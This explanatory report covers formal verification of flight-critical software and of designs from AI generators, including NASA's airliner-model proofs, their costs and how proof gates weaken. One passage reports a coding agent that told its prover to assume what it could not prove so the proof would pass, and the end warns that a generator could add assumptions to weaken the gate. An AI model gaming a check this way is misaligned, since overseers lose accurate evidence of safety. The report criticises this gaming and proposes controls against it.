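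Systems that act with little or no human involvement appear only in draft guidance. EASA (2026) released a third issue of its AI concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. An autonomous network controller would fall in that category, so its developer has no settled European rule to follow.

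### What a NASA study of an airliner model cost

*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes the work behind a set of proofs in unusual detail. A team of four verification experts, a senior software engineer and an aerospace engineer studied the guidance and control part of the Transport Class Model, NASA's Simulink simulation of a mid-size, twin-engine airliner. Another NASA centre had built the whole model, which has about 5,700 blocks.

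The model came without written requirements. The team started with 88 guidance, navigation and control requirements based on federal regulations, and used Boeing 737 training manuals to turn them into 20 checkable properties. Three concerned functions the model lacked, such as spoilers, the panels on a wing that reduce lift. The team proved the other 17 after correcting the model and clarifying some properties.

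The faults found and corrected included components that produced commands while switched off and pilot controls that did not override the autopilot on all three axes. Brat and colleagues attribute both faults to the incomplete model they had received, so these were not necessarily defects in any flight software. They also found two conflicting properties. One required the flight-path control to engage whenever the pilot selected it, while the other required it to give way to altitude control near the chosen altitude.

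The model checker, PKind, proved 11 of the properties directly, in an average of about two seconds each. It could not prove the other six within five hours, and two other tools also failed. The team had to break these six into smaller claims by hand.

One of the six was that the guidance system can climb at a chosen rate. The team divided it into four claims about separate components:

- When the pilot selects flight-path control and leaves the stick alone, that controller engages.
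- When the pilot has not selected altitude control, the altitude controller does not engage.
- An altitude controller that is not engaged sends no command.
- An engaged flight-path controller changes the pitch command in the right direction.

Together, these imply that the flight-path controller is in charge and commands a climb when the aircraft is climbing too slowly. They do not show that the aircraft then climbs, because the proof did not include its aerodynamics. The aerospace experts used their judgement to confirm that it would.

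The study took about three person-months, which the team divided roughly as follows.

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Finding the properties | 0.25 |
| Expressing them in the model's signals | 0.50 |
| Stating assumptions about the physics | 0.50 |
| Breaking up the hard properties | 0.25 |
| Running the verification | 0.20 |
| Preparing a safety case | 0.50 |

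That is about four working days for each proved property. Running the verification took only 6% of the total, while working out what to prove and what to assume took about six times as long. The team had expected to need an aerospace expert but underestimated how much they would need one.

The study's total is a poor guide to costs in 2026. Solvers have improved, and language models can now draft formulas and proofs. But faster proving saves little because proving was already the smallest item, and people still have to find the mistakes in drafted formulas. The study also covered only a Simulink model, not the compiled code or the tests on a flight computer that level A would require.

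### Proof in industrial use

Airbus replaced some of its unit tests with unit proofs, which apply to avionics code rather than to a model. If a programmer later changes the code but the requirement stays the same, the proof tool can often repeat the proof without new human work, whereas a set of tests may need new cases.

Astrée, the analyser that Airbus used on its fly-by-wire software, has a narrower purpose. Brat and colleagues cite a project that used it to rule out run-time errors in a C version of the automatic docking software for Jules Verne, a European cargo craft that served the International Space Station. The result does not show that the software kept to a safe approach speed. Proving that would require a model of the spacecraft's motion.

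Most of the industrial evidence is about stable software written by people or conventional code generators. Engineers could prepare requirements and tools once and use them for years, which is the best case for formal methods. A language model or optimizer can change the software's design much more often.

### A new candidate every few minutes

As an invented example, suppose a generator produces a docking candidate every five minutes, or 288 a day, and each check takes five seconds. The checks use 24 minutes of computing a day, which costs almost nothing. If the check can't decide 2% of the candidates and an engineer spends an hour on each of those, that work takes nearly six hours a day.

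The project can avoid this by rejecting undecided candidates automatically, as a strict gate does. That works as long as enough other candidates pass. If none pass, generating more will not explain why, and an engineer has to find out whether the candidates are unsafe, the certificate has the wrong form, or the requirements conflict.

Changing a requirement also takes human time. When Jain and colleagues tightened the docking speed limit, every GPT-6 Astra design they re-checked lost its certificate. The computer could detect this in moments, but somebody had to decide on the new limit and confirm that the formula expressed it. In a project like NASA's, a new requirement would also need its own physical assumptions.

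A generator can add verification work by changing the structure of the software. The NASA team's proof about climbing depended on the signals between the autopilot's logic and its two controllers. If a language model merged those components, the proof might have to be redone even if the aircraft flew the same way. A project can limit this by keeping the interfaces fixed and letting the generator change only the inside of each component. Brat and colleagues point out that engineers can then reuse the proofs about unchanged components.

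Approval for flight is slower still. If the reviews and target tests for one release took six weeks, the generator would produce about 12,000 more candidates in the meantime. The FAA expects that having to assess each update will limit how often developers can release one. A fast gate therefore helps most during development, when it discards bad designs before anyone spends time on them. It does little to shorten the approval of the team's final design.

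### How a check becomes weaker

When a required proof fails, a team can improve the design, or it can ease the requirement by obtaining a waiver, proving a narrower property or adding an assumption. Any of the last three can be reasonable, but a deadline makes them all more tempting. Public accounts of a team waiving a formal gate to meet a deadline are hard to find, partly because few projects have had such a gate. The documented cases cover only parts of this problem.

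In the NASA study, Brat and colleagues narrowed a requirement that the aircraft can climb to a claim about the direction of a pitch command, because their tools could not handle the physics. They explained the change openly and did not blame the schedule. But someone who read only "17 of 17 properties proved" would overestimate what the proofs show.

In one documented case of added assumptions, Philipp's coding agent told the prover to assume what it could not prove. No manager had set a deadline, but the agent's goal was to get the proof to pass, and adding an assumption was an easy way to do that.

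The best-documented case of schedule pressure is Mars Polar Lander, which had no formal gate. JPL's review board found that much of the contractor's development staff had worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few had worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one engineer, so colleagues had little chance to question the work. Even with a formal gate, those people would still have had to notice the missing touchdown requirement and write it down.

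A project can make such changes visible by controlling the specification and the list of assumptions as carefully as the code. If a candidate passes only after someone has changed either of them, the record should include the change, the reason for it and an independent reviewer's approval. DO-178C already requires controlled changes and documented reviews for airborne software. If the generator runs continuously, the checker also needs to reject any candidate that adds assumptions. Otherwise, the generator could weaken the gate faster than people can review the changes.
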